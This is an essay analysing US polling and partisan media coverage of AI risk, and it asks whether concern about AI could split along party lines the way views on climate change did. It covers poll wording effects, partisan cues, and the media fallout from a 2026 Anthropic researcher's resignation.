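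People notice the burdens of precautions against both the virus and AI, but not the benefits. They can also take cues from their party about how much to worry about either danger. Hannity and Carlson both told stories about the virus that suited a conservative audience. Hannity blamed Democrats and Carlson blamed China, and only Carlson's story made viewers more careful. Nothing about the virus itself required Republicans to worry less, and the same is true of AI.

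The pandemic also gave people much more feedback than AI risk does. Case and death counts appeared every day, so anyone who predicted in March that the virus would be gone by April could find out within weeks that they were wrong. Many people fell ill or knew someone who had. A warning about losing control of AI systems may go years without a comparable test. The partisan gap over COVID-19 persisted despite this feedback, even among people whose lives were at risk, so there is little reason to expect that facts alone would close a similar gap over AI.

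Most precautions against AI risk have the advantage of not requiring the whole public to take part. Distancing and vaccination depended on hundreds of millions of separate decisions, which is probably why trust in other people mattered so much. A rule that companies must test new models before release binds a small number of firms, and it works just as well if a third of the country thinks it is unnecessary. Distrust would matter instead in elections and legislatures, where it could keep the rule from passing or lead to its repeal.

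Business also plays a different role in AI risk, because AI companies sell the source of the danger they warn about. No company was selling the virus, and nobody had any use for it. Suspicion fell on those who sold the remedy, as when Fox programs attacked lobbying by "Big Pharma". Many of the Americans who trusted medicine least already believed that doctors were motivated by money, even though doctors had not made the virus.

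## Where the public agrees about AI risk, and where it does not

Most Americans in both parties worry about AI. They agree less about how serious the danger is, and even less about what they would give up to reduce it. The shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer differ by 2 to 24 percentage points depending on the question, so a poll result on AI is hard to interpret without knowing how the question was worded.

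### Concern

In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned, 73 percent in all. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred could honestly be "somewhat concerned" about what AI "could potentially" do, so far fewer than 73 percent may expect a catastrophe. In March 2025 only 37 percent told YouGov they were concerned that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI. Concern has probably grown since then, but the two polls also used different wording and different kinds of samples.

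*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. In late September 2026, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. Majorities of both parties said it was too fast, but more Democrats (76 percent) than Republicans (54 percent) held this view.

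Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited people at random. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, but the numbers depended on whether people could give a middle answer. When Quinnipiac offered none, 34 percent expected AI to do more good than harm. When Pew Research Center and Gallup offered one, only 9 percent chose the positive answer. Roser left out polls of volunteers from online panels because they can be very inaccurate. One such poll found that 20 percent of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a random sample the same question, the figure was 3 percent.

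The Pew Research Center has the longest record of public concern about AI. Since 2021 it has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The totals below come from Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). The party figures come from Anderson and Bishop's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025), and Roser.

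| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| Democrats | 31% | 46% | 51% | 56% |
| Republicans | mid-40s | 59% | 50% | 49% |

The share of Americans worried about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, to 52 percent in 2023. It has hardly changed since, but only because Democrats became more worried while Republicans became less so. In June 2025 the shares in the two parties were almost equal, which Tech Brew called a rare consensus. A year later the share was 7 points higher among Democrats. Pew's margin of error in 2026 was 1.8 points for the whole sample, or about 3.6 points for a gap between two halves of it, so the new gap is probably real. The parties may have been almost equal in 2025 only because rising worry among Democrats was passing falling worry among Republicans.

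Americans' views of AI risk can differ more by age than by party. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults online in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. Among those aged 18 to 25, 57 percent considered AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 44 percent of those 65 or older. Democrats and Republicans differed less, at 49 and 47 percent. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes toward AI had worsened most among young adults in the past year.

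### What the danger is

Pollsters rarely test what people know about AI, but they ask what people expect it to do. The public agrees most clearly about jobs. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 70 percent of Americans said AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56 percent in April 2025. The public seems surer of this than economists, who are divided, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

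Some expectations about AI differ by party. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a June and July 2026 survey of 1,320 adults on AI's impact over the next ten years. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect harm to jobs (66 percent versus 50 percent) and to the environment (58 percent versus 37 percent). Majorities of both parties expected harm to privacy and to children's safety online. In an earlier round, in February and March 2026, 57 percent of each party expected AI to benefit medical research.

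People also disagree about which danger to worry about most. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so. People who fear misuse might want checks on who can use a powerful model, while those who fear autonomous agents might care more about whether developers can shut them down. But the question made people choose, and many may fear both.

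The widest partisan gap is over how serious the danger is. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll for *The Economist* in which 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Eleven months earlier, Eom and colleagues had found almost no difference between the parties on a similar question. A gap may have opened in between, since YouGov's poll came in the month when the heads of AI companies issued their warnings. But Eom and colleagues also combined the top two answers on a five-point scale, while YouGov's figure includes only people who said "very serious", so the parties might agree that AI is dangerous and differ in how strongly they feel about it.

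### Safeguards and speed

Almost everyone supports safety rules in general. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91 percent said it was important for the United States to set guardrails for AI, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Only 9 percent opposed the standards. This result is stronger than most because the question mentioned a drawback, though most respondents would not expect that drawback to affect them personally.

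*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. When asked to choose among several policies, voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered. The second result is more informative, because people tend to agree with statements that a pollster puts to them and few would argue against an off switch.

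There is less support for stopping AI development. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, just under two-thirds of adults backed an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options in September 2026, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Many people who support a pause when asked only about a pause would probably choose a slowdown if they could. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

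How a poll mentions China can change the result. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In a Politico poll nine months later, 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Fox's respondents could choose caution without accepting that China would take the lead, while Politico's had to consider that possibility.

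People also disagree about what is at stake. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 36 percent said China was already ahead in developing AI, 12 percent said the United States was, and a third were not sure. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was ahead (43 to 30 percent), but less likely to consider American leadership highly important.

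Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) found that in February and March, 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. This gap is much wider than ScienceBlog's account of opinion in early 2026 suggested. Even among the few people who expected AI to have a very positive impact, 43 percent said the government had done too little.

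| | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Concern** | | | | |
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | June 2026 | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | Sept. 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| **Facts** | | | | |
| AI is very or extremely risky for society (Eom and colleagues) | Oct. 2025 | 49% | 47% | 2 |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | Sept. 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
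| AI will have a negative effect on jobs (Annenberg) | June–July 2026 | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| **Policy** | | | | |
| The most powerful AI needs an off switch (AI Policy Institute) | June 2026 | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| American leadership in AI is extremely or very important (Pew) | June 2026 | 34% | 54% | 20 |

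Republicans and Democrats are closest on general unease about AI and on a safeguard that requires no sacrifice from them. They are further apart on whether AI is moving too fast and whether the government has done enough. With a Republican in the White House, some people may answer those two questions according to their opinion of the president, but that would not explain why the parties also differ over jobs.

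### Trust in companies and parties

Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent said they had little or no trust in them, including 45 percent who had none. Only 3 percent had a lot. Many people may therefore ignore a company's warning, as Group B did in the example. But distrust can also help people agree on policy, because those who do not believe a company's safety claims have a reason to want someone else to check them.

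It is less clear whom the public would trust to write the rules. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republican Party more, and 39 percent trusted neither. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better equipped to handle the issue. A poll that makes people pick a party can hide this distrust. In April, Fox News (2026) reported that 51 percent of voters preferred the Democrats on AI and 46 percent the Republicans, which makes voters seem more committed to a party than they do in the AP-NORC results. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats have also become more skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate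 AI.

AI is less partisan than other issues in American politics, but it still divides the parties sharply. In early 2026 Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 presidential election, would have handled AI regulation better than Donald Trump. Seventy-three percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said she would. The 65-point gap was the smallest of any issue in the survey. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

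### Worry and priority

People can be very concerned about AI and still vote based on other issues, such as the price of groceries. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after prominent public warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news outlets reported suicides linked to chatbots.

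These figures predate the AI incidents and company warnings of 2026, so AI may rank higher now. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, but they were rating goals for AI policy, so the poll doesn't show how AI ranks against other issues.

Data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI systems run on, have made AI a bigger political issue. Ortutay and Sanders describe them as a prominent topic in major races before the November 2026 midterms. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 49 to 61 percent in about four months, while views of AI's effect on the country barely changed. Someone who objects to a data center may be thinking of electricity bills and have no opinion about runaway AI, so a politician who wins votes on the issue has not necessarily won support for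 safety tests.

### Other countries

Americans are among the more pessimistic people in the world about AI. In Ipsos's *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, most Americans see AI's current effect on society as mixed, but 35 percent call it negative and only 10 percent positive. Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

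General feelings about AI are only a rough guide to whether countries could agree on its dangers. A nurse in Brazil who is excited about AI diagnosis might be as eager as any American to keep AI away from biological weapons. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* notes that around 60 percent of people in various polls, including one by the British government, were concerned about losing control of AI, but those polls are mostly Western.

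Sound evidence on Chinese public opinion about AI is scarce. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law et al., 2025) reports that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than Americans and Britons. But the review concentrates on North America and Europe and warns against applying its findings elsewhere. Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticize a technology that their government promotes. Even if their optimism is sincere, it does not show whether the Chinese public would oppose a joint slowdown with the United States, since people can expect great benefits from AI and still want it to develop carefully.

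### Why divided audiences might agree

Americans who get their news from different places share a good deal of worry about AI and want many of the same safeguards. This suggests that people can agree about AI risk without a shared media environment, although the agreement may be shallower than it looks or may come from something they still share.

Some of the agreement clearly comes from vague questions. Almost anyone can support "guardrails", and support falls when a question offers a milder alternative or mentions losing ground to China. Vagueness can't explain all of the agreement, because voters also chose mandatory standards over specific alternatives. Pollsters could measure its effect by asking a random half of respondents about safety standards in general and the other half about a particular law, including who would do the testing and how long it could delay a product. If the parties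 agreed only on the general version, their agreement would be of little use to a legislature.

People may also not hold these opinions very firmly. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that AI is not at the front of most people's minds and that around 20 percent answer "not sure" to some questions about it. Annenberg's surveys allow a better test, because 1,241 people took part in both rounds. Their answers about AI's effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64 between rounds, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position and 0 that first answers did not predict second ones. That is almost as stable as their reports of how often they used AI, at 0.66. Most people therefore seem to have a real opinion about AI's overall effect, although the 0.64 figure leaves out 152 people, probably because they were unsure at least once. Opinions on a particular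 rule may be much weaker. Researchers could test this by telling randomly chosen people that their party opposes the rule and seeing how many change their minds.

Personal experience of AI could produce agreement without any news, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of public worry. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026. Pew's other surveys show that concern stayed almost level over those years, having jumped before most people used chatbots. Worry is also more common among people who don't use AI. In the summer of 2026, Annenberg found that 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to affect the country badly, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. This doesn't show that using AI reassures people, because those who like it are more likely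 to use it.

Countries show the opposite pattern. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports that wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to be more fearful, perhaps for reasons unrelated to use. Being harmed by AI may also affect people's views more than using it does. Heavy users and non-users were about equally pessimistic about jobs (57 and 58 percent), and a translator can lose work to AI without ever using a chatbot. A survey that followed the same people for several years could show whether they became more worried after AI affected their jobs.

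Americans may agree about AI risk because outlets with different political leanings reported similar concerns. Fox News reported in December 2025 that voters wanted to go slow on AI. In March 2026 the conservative *Washington Times* reported an NBC News poll in which 57 percent of voters thought AI's costs outweighed its benefits (The Washington Times (2026)). Two stories about polls are weak evidence about coverage as a whole. But if coverage was broadly similar, Americans kept a common news agenda even as they split into separate audiences, and their agreement did not arise without shared news. That agreement could then weaken if the outlets began to tell different stories about AI, as Hannity and Carlson did about the virus.

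Some of the alarm about AI also predates today's divided media audiences. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that people relate to *The Terminator*, the 1984 film about murderous machines. A fear people learned from films decades ago could persist no matter where they get their news.

To separate the influence of news from that of films and experience, researchers could compare how much each channel has covered AI risk since 2022 with changes in its viewers' opinions. Because viewers choose their channels, the researchers would also need something that affects what people watch but is unrelated to their opinions, such as the channel numbers that Simonov and colleagues used to study Fox News during the pandemic. If people who happened to see little coverage of AI became just as worried as everyone else, the news would probably not be the main cause of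 their worry.

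## How AI risk can become a party issue

Worry about AI is common in both American parties, but it could still split along party lines. News outlets with different politics might stress different harms, party leaders might take sides, and supporters might follow their own leaders or recoil from the other party's. The last step depends on party cues, which are signals from a party's leaders or media about what its supporters should think. The science of AI risk is beyond what most people can judge, and *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes party cues as shortcuts that people use most on such issues.

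A party split can be hard to see in national polls. Suppose 60 percent of each party's supporters favor a law requiring safety tests for AI models, and the rest oppose it. Party A's leaders then endorse the law, and a quarter of the opponents in their party change their minds, raising the party's support to 70 percent. Party B's leaders attack the law, and a quarter of the law's supporters in their party turn against it, lowering the party's support to 45 percent. The partisan gap has grown from 0 to 25 points, but if the parties are the same size, national support has fallen only from 60 to 57.5 percent.

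### How climate change split the parties

Climate change is the best-measured example. In 1998 Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to tell Gallup that global warming had already begun (46 and 47 percent). By 2008 the figures were 76 and 41 percent (Guber 2013, *A Cooling Climate for Change?*). Most of the gap came from Democrats becoming convinced, as the Republican figure fell only 6 points. By 2010 the parties were further apart on the environment than on any other issue in Gallup's surveys, including health care, terrorism and illegal immigration.

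Members of Congress were already voting along party lines on environmental issues in the early 1970s, but surveys over the next two decades found that party had little to do with how much the public worried about the environment. An early sign of change came in 1997, when Jon Krosnick and colleagues polled Americans before and after the debate over the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases. Overall opinion barely moved, but people had begun to follow the leaders they trusted. This effect was strongest among those who had known little about global warming.

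Guber found that Democrats and Republicans separated on global warming only as people learned about the issue and where their leaders stood. The share of Americans who told Gallup that they did not understand global warming at all fell from 22 percent in 1992 to 3 percent in 2010. *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) found a similar pattern in ten Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010. Among Democrats, concern rose with education, but among Republicans this link was weaker or reversed. A campaign to teach people about AI risk could also divide them by party if they learn which side their party is on.

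None of this proves that leaders caused the split, but Merkley and Stecula (2020) tested the idea more directly in *Party Cues in the News*. They combined nearly 200 polls into a measure of climate skepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly back to 1986, and used software to track party cues in news coverage. Cues from Democratic leaders were the most consistent predictor of skepticism, including among Republicans. When Democrats spoke up more for climate science, Republican skepticism later rose. According to Big Think, changes in opinion did not predict later changes in the cues. The researchers also ran an experiment in which about 3,000 Americans read a statement about the scientific consensus along with a cue from a Republican or a Democrat. The results were consistent with those from the polls and news coverage.

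Republican voters may therefore have been reacting against Democrats more than following their own leaders. This would help explain why the gap among voters was already 35 points in 2008, when, according to Jaffe (2018), leading politicians of both parties still agreed on what the research implied. But some Republican politicians were sending skeptical cues. When heavy snow fell on Washington in February 2010, Senator James Inhofe encouraged his grandchildren to build an igloo on Capitol Hill and named it "Al Gore's new home".

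Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, did more than almost anyone to publicize global warming, notably in the film *An Inconvenient Truth*. Guber is tempted to conclude that activists like Gore also helped to politicize it. Between the film's release and 2010, the share of Americans who saw solid evidence of global warming fell from 77 to 59 percent, with most of the drop among Republicans. But a deep recession and a scandal over climate scientists' leaked emails happened in the same years, so the film's effect is unknown.

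Some beliefs don't depend on party cues. In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) found that conservatives who followed the news more were more skeptical about climate change, but no more skeptical about evolution. People probably learn what to think about evolution from church and family. A fear of AI from watching *The Terminator* may be similarly hard for a politician to remove. Opinions about which agency should test new models are probably much easier to shape, because few people already have one.

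### Do leaders follow voters?

Perhaps voters influence party leaders more than leaders influence voters. Politicians read polls and want to be reelected, so a party's leaders may adopt what its voters already think. A split among leaders would then result from a split among voters. Leaders do respond to what happens around them. *Time to Wake Up* (2021) analyzes speeches about climate change in Congress from 1996 to 2015 and finds that the speeches adapted to news stories and outside events.

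Merkley and Stecula's timing evidence counts against this view, at least for climate change. It is not decisive, because a skilled politician may notice voters' opinions changing before polls show it. Their experiment avoids this problem, but it recruited participants from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and reading one message is very different from hearing cues for years.

The evidence on AI is mixed. Republicans' worry about AI had already fallen by 2025, so President Trump's September 2026 remark that fears of an AI takeover were a hoax can't have caused the fall. But his administration had already been promoting AI and loosening its regulation before that remark. Voters' general unease about AI could also push leaders to say something about it, while leaders' cues could determine which rule their voters support.

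### What left and right outlets report

Editors provide cues too, as party leaders do, by choosing which harms to report. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines how this choice varies by country and political leaning. The researchers searched for English-language articles about AI that outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa had published online between January 2022 and October 2024. They found 921,057 links, and 178,172 remained after they removed press-release services and sites that republish other outlets' news. They were able to download 31,252 of those articles.

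The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, pick out the articles that described effects of AI and summarize each harmful one. It found 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles. The model sorted the harms into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalog that combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. To check the results, they labeled samples of 300 items by hand. On a 0-to-1 measure of accuracy, the model scored 0.82 at finding articles with effects and 0.90 at sorting harms. It also summarized the harms correctly in 48 of 50 articles.

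Outlets in different countries stressed different harms. The percentages here are shares of articles that reported some harm, and one article could count in several categories. Economic and environmental harm appeared in 45 percent of South African articles and 25 percent of Israeli ones. Misuse, which includes scams, cyberattacks and propaganda, was most common in Australia (39 percent) and the United Kingdom (38 percent) and least common in the United States (31 percent). Safety failures, which include loss of control, appeared in 14 to 21 percent of articles in every country.

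For the United States, Allaham and colleagues also compared 69 news sites by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check.

| Harm | Left-leaning sites | Right-leaning sites |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 36.2%, such as AI helping to spread far-right claims about voter fraud | 43.1%, such as the government making AI "woke" |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9%, such as mortgage software that rejects applicants of color | 36.1%, such as an image generator that drew America's founders as people of color |
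| Economic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Left and right outlets often used the same category, such as safety failures, for nearly opposite fears. Left-leaning sites wrote about AI that works badly, like a chatbot with crude guardrails that users can easily break, while right-leaning sites wrote about AI that is dangerously capable and could escape human control or wipe out humanity. In these years, the fear that Trump later called a hoax was more typical of right-wing than left-wing coverage of AI safety, so fear of extinction by AI is not inherently left-wing.

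The right-leaning results rest on few articles. Only 5.8 percent of the American articles, or roughly 460, came from sites rated "right", and three sites (Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller) supplied about three-quarters of them. NewsBusters exists to criticize liberal bias in the media, which may partly explain why bias is so prominent in the results. The "right-center" group, which included Fox Business but was dominated by *Forbes* and *Fortune*, wrote about economic harm more than any other group (40.2 percent), so coverage did not change steadily from left to right.

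The sample also leaves out television and most paywalled articles, and it ends before Trump's second term. The researchers chose the examples of partisan language as illustrations, so they don't show how common such language is. The earlier British studies they cite had mixed results. One from 2018 found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and national security while left-leaning ones stressed ethics, but a 2023 study of headlines found no strong polarization.

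### One resignation, several stories

A resignation in September 2026 shows how one warning can spread through divided media. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had quit Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, had replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan.

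The warning reached different audiences despite the fragmented media. *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), from Pakistan's The News International, reports more than 100 million views within days and three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate backing the same bill. By September 25, the count was 173 million. One person can account for several views, but conservative American sites and a Chinese news portal also covered the resignation.

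Conservative outlets gave different accounts of the resignations at Anthropic. *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026) ran on the conservative site Townhall under a headline that called the story "a Lot More Complicated". Townhall's editors tagged it "AI fearmongering" and "Bernie Sanders", after the left-wing senator. Two days later RedState, which has the same owner, published *Second Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Quits* (Becker, 2026) with the tags "AI whistleblower" and "AI risks". Tags are weak evidence of what an article argues, but conservative media do not seem to have settled on one account in the first week. Similarly, two Fox News hosts told opposite stories about the coronavirus in February 2020.

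A much clearer cue came on September 14. In six posts, Trump dismissed the idea that AI would take over the world and compared it to "the Global Warming Scam", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), an AFP report. The comparison linked AI to one of the most partisan issues in American politics. Trump also wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president.

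Outlets on both sides reported the posts. On the right, *'Deviants' foul play'* (Kovacs, 2026) described Trump as "shatter[ing]" apocalyptic fears. On the left, *Trump Launches Jaw-Dropping AI Conspiracy Theory Self-Own* (Ewall-Wice, 2026) and Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026) mocked him. Readers of all three learned the same fact on about the same day, but they could also tell from the headline whose side the editors were on, and the argument was now about Trump as much as about AI.

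### The backlash

Trump's allies then looked for a person to associate with the fear. For *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a memo that was circulating in the White House that month. Its author, a political adviser to Trump who works outside the White House, attacked effective altruism, a movement that tries to make charity do as much good as possible and has long funded work on AI safety. The adviser accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of the people who built it. Amodei denies being a member.

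Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also called for slower AI development, but sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's allies found Amodei an easy target because of his politics. If Republicans react against warnings from the other camp, as they seem to have done with climate change, then tying the call for a slowdown to Amodei is an effective way to discredit it. Criticism also came from a Democratic donor with money in an AI company, who told the reporters that the movement's claims about AI safety were nonsense.

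Others questioned where Coxon's warning had come from. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argued that Coxon had feared AI long before he joined the companies and had timed his exit with help from a network of activists. Goertzel develops AI, so he has an interest in the debate, but he accepted that Coxon's fear was sincere. The publication Pirate Wires went further. Citing unnamed sources, it claimed that a public relations firm with many AI safety clients had booked Coxon's interviews, though Coxon had said he was not working with any outside organization. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the Pirate Wires post to a conservative forum in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*.

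If that claim is true, it damages Coxon's credibility about how the campaign worked, but it has little bearing on whether AI is dangerous, because people with a real warning also want publicity. It would also explain some of the warning's reach, so the number of interviews would be poor evidence of how many people independently shared the concern.

The most consequential accusation was against METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In a post on X, the blogger Kevin Bass (Bass, 2026) claimed that METR depends on donors whose wealth is largely Anthropic stock. By Bass's account, one foundation's holding grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months, and the same money pays for journalism about AI risk. Bass concluded that METR can't judge Anthropic independently. These claims are unverified. Even if Bass is right about the funding, that would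 be a reason to check METR's findings but wouldn't prove them wrong.

Independent testing was supposed to help people who distrust the companies, but it can't if they also distrust the testers. *Anthropic大瓜被扒出* (2026), published on the Chinese portal Phoenix (凤凰网), repeated the accusation under a headline about whether the AI apocalypse was really a business. It reported that the post had an audience of nearly 6 million on X and that the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a longtime skeptic of such fears, had shared it.

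Safety advocates accused their critics of the same thing. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts from X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". Each one spiked right after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or political groups that the industry funds, though some had no known ties and a few were on the left.

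Johnston writes from the safety side, and the method can't show how much of the backlash was organized. Such a prominent warning would be expected to draw a sudden rise in criticism, coordinated or not. Johnston also searched for critics and did not count posts by safety advocates in the same way, so the data don't show which side campaigned harder. Johnston acknowledges that well-funded groups are promoting concern about AI. Someone who hears only that the other side is paid could easily come to trust neither side, like Group B in the earlier example, whose members learned nothing from any company's warning.

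### Signs that voters are sorting

Some sorting by party had begun before any of this. The Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2024 and in February 2026 how much confidence they had in the government and in companies to handle AI. The figures for each party include people who lean toward it.

| Little or no confidence in | Democrats, 2024 | Republicans, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2026 |
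|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 70% | 74% | 61% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 60% | 65% | 53% |

The reversal in the first row probably reflects the change from a Democratic to a Republican president more than any change in views of AI. The second row is more worrying for anyone who hopes to keep AI out of party politics. The partisan gap over companies grew from 1 point to 12 while the national total stayed at 59 percent, as in the example of the two parties and the testing law.

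The Axios Harris poll on corporate reputations found something similar. OpenAI's reputation was 1 point better among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points better in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). The gap for Anthropic was only 1 point, but the results came out in May, so they can't show whether that gap changed after Trump's allies began attacking Amodei in September. The newspaper's claim that Democrats have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies is too strong, since it also reports that 35 percent of Democrats had become more positive about AI in the past year.

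### Conservatives who worry about AI

The right is divided over AI companies. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide from the American broadcaster NPR, describes a debate among many factions rather than two sides. The people it pictures include David Sacks, who plays down the danger, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who has attacked the AI industry from the right.

Focus groups suggest that ordinary conservatives can be persuaded too, but not by every messenger. In July 2026 Engagious tested a message that cited warnings from Musk, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

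Conservatives remained wary of "more regulation" but were more open to specific measures, such as government testing and an off switch for use in a crisis. Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Liberals also liked the specific measures, though some doubted the government would enforce them competently. In the first round, participants supported the proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

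The groups were small, and Engagious was looking for a message that would build support for safety rules. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the Hugging Face story may not fully explain the results. More importantly, the tests took place before Trump called the fears a hoax. They show how conservatives may respond to an argument about AI when no party leader has told them what to think, and that situation may not recur.

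### Should safety advocates take sides?

Safety advocates disagree about whether to work with openly partisan allies. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that they should. In garrison's view, a politician who takes up a popular cause that people care about looks better without making the cause look worse. Trump gave way on tariffs and on a federal operation in Minneapolis under fierce partisan criticism, because the public was on his critics' side. When Bernie Sanders opposed a company's surveillance cameras, many right-wing users shared his post approvingly while insulting him. Trump may also be the one person who could order a pause in AI development, and partisan figures have many of the biggest audiences that could put pressure on him.

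Climate change has stayed bitterly partisan even though major climate policies are popular. If Merkley and Stecula are right, prominent Democrats who campaigned for climate science made Republicans more skeptical, and a Democratic campaign about AI could have the same effect. The damage might also last, because most federal laws need votes from both parties in the Senate, and without a law, a president can reverse a concession once the pressure fades.

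The comparison is not entirely fair to garrison, whose argument requires an issue to be salient as well as popular. Climate change was not very salient in 2010, when Americans worried about it less than about any of the seven other environmental problems on Gallup's list. AI may be different, since Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which its salience rose more in one week of September 2026 than in the whole previous year. On the other hand, tariffs raise prices that people pay every week, while safety rules are meant to prevent harms that most people have never seen. Voters may keep their own views on issues like tariffs but adopt their party's position on issues like AI safety.

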